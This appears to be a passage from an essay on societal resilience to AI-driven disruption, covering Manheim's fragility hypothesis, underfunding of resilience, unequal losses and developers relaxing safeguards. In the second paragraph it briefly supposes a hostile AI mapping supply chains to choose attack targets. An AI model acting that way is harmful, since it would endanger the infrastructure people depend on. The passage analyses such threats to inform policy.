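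Manheim says that the hypothesis fails if its assumptions are wrong. It assumes that at least one critical system keeps gaining efficiency at the expense of resilience, that society does not become rich enough to easily afford backups of everything, and that some weaknesses remain hard to find. Computer networks are a partial counterexample, because engineers designed them to keep working when parts fail. However, the engineers planned for failures they expected, and an intelligent attacker would look for others.

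AI might weaken the last assumption by mapping supply chains and finding the next pigment factory before it closes. A hostile AI could make the same map and choose its targets from it. Defenders have an advantage if companies share private supplier information with them, but they still have to pay for a second factory after finding the weakness.

Manheim and RAND can both be right, since people may be very hard to exterminate even if their civilization is easy to break.

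### Who pays for resilience

Manheim points out that a company cannot lose more than it has, even if its failure brings down half an industry. It will therefore buy less protection than society needs.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience could also be a competitive advantage. Jackson expects AI accidents to become common because developers are adding unpredictable agents to complex systems that leave little time to correct mistakes. A country that adopts advanced AI later but loses less to such accidents could then overtake the country that developed it first. This gives governments and companies a selfish reason to invest in resilience, but mainly against frequent, moderate losses. It is a weaker reason to prepare for a catastrophe that would ruin their competitors too.

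Known spending on resilience is small. By February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had offered up to £4 million, in grants of up to £200,000 each, for projects to safeguard societal systems. £4 million is roughly the price of one large power transformer. Microsoft and OpenAI had created a $2 million fund for work such as marking AI-generated media and teaching people about AI risks. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024.

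The largest promise comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, which has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to AI resilience. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) reports that the foundation also pledged $1 billion in grants in March. According to OpenAI, the foundation expects to spend at least that much over a year across AI resilience, life sciences, jobs and community programs, including the first part of the $25 billion. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* reports that the resilience program's initial focus includes the effects of AI on children and young people, which may be valuable work but would not help a country restart its power grid after an attack.

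Climate policy offers a rough comparison. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27 percent of climate finance goes to adaptation, and the rest mostly to reducing emissions. Nobody has a similar figure for AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists helping institutions recover from disruptions as one of its goals, but it also notes that nobody knows what the future incidents will be, which makes budgets hard to set. Backup power, food reserves and manual controls are the easiest to justify because they are useful against many possible incidents, including storms and accidents.

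### Losses that recovery does not repair

Restoring a system does not reverse the deaths caused by its failure. Spain restarted its grid within a day, yet at least seven people there died from causes linked to the blackout, such as candle fires and generator fumes. Recovery also cannot begin if the damage never ends, as would be the case if mirror bacteria became established in the soil.

The model's average capacity doesn't show how losses are distributed. A capacity of 90 might mean that everyone loses a tenth of their electricity, or that a tenth of the population loses all of it. Wealthy households can buy generators and store food, while a patient on a breathing machine may not survive the first night. Jackson acknowledges that his argument about national advantage leaves out how gains and losses fall on different people.

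*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes estimating resilience from the capacities and resources that are supposed to produce it, since resilience itself is hard to observe before a shock. Separate estimates for regions and income groups would be more useful than one national score because they could show differences between those groups. The estimates would still be predictions, and a rehearsal or a real emergency could prove them wrong.

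Greater tolerance for attacks can also lead developers to do less to prevent them. Suppose the society in the model doubles its repairs to 10 points a month, so that it can bear an attack every month instead of every two months. If AI developers respond by relaxing their safeguards until twice as many attacks succeed, capacity stays the same but twice as many people get hurt. Developers have some reason to do this because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, they bear only part of the potential harm from the risks they create. Governments could counter this by making developers pay for the damage their systems cause, including the cost of recovery, so that careless developers do not pay less when repairs improve.
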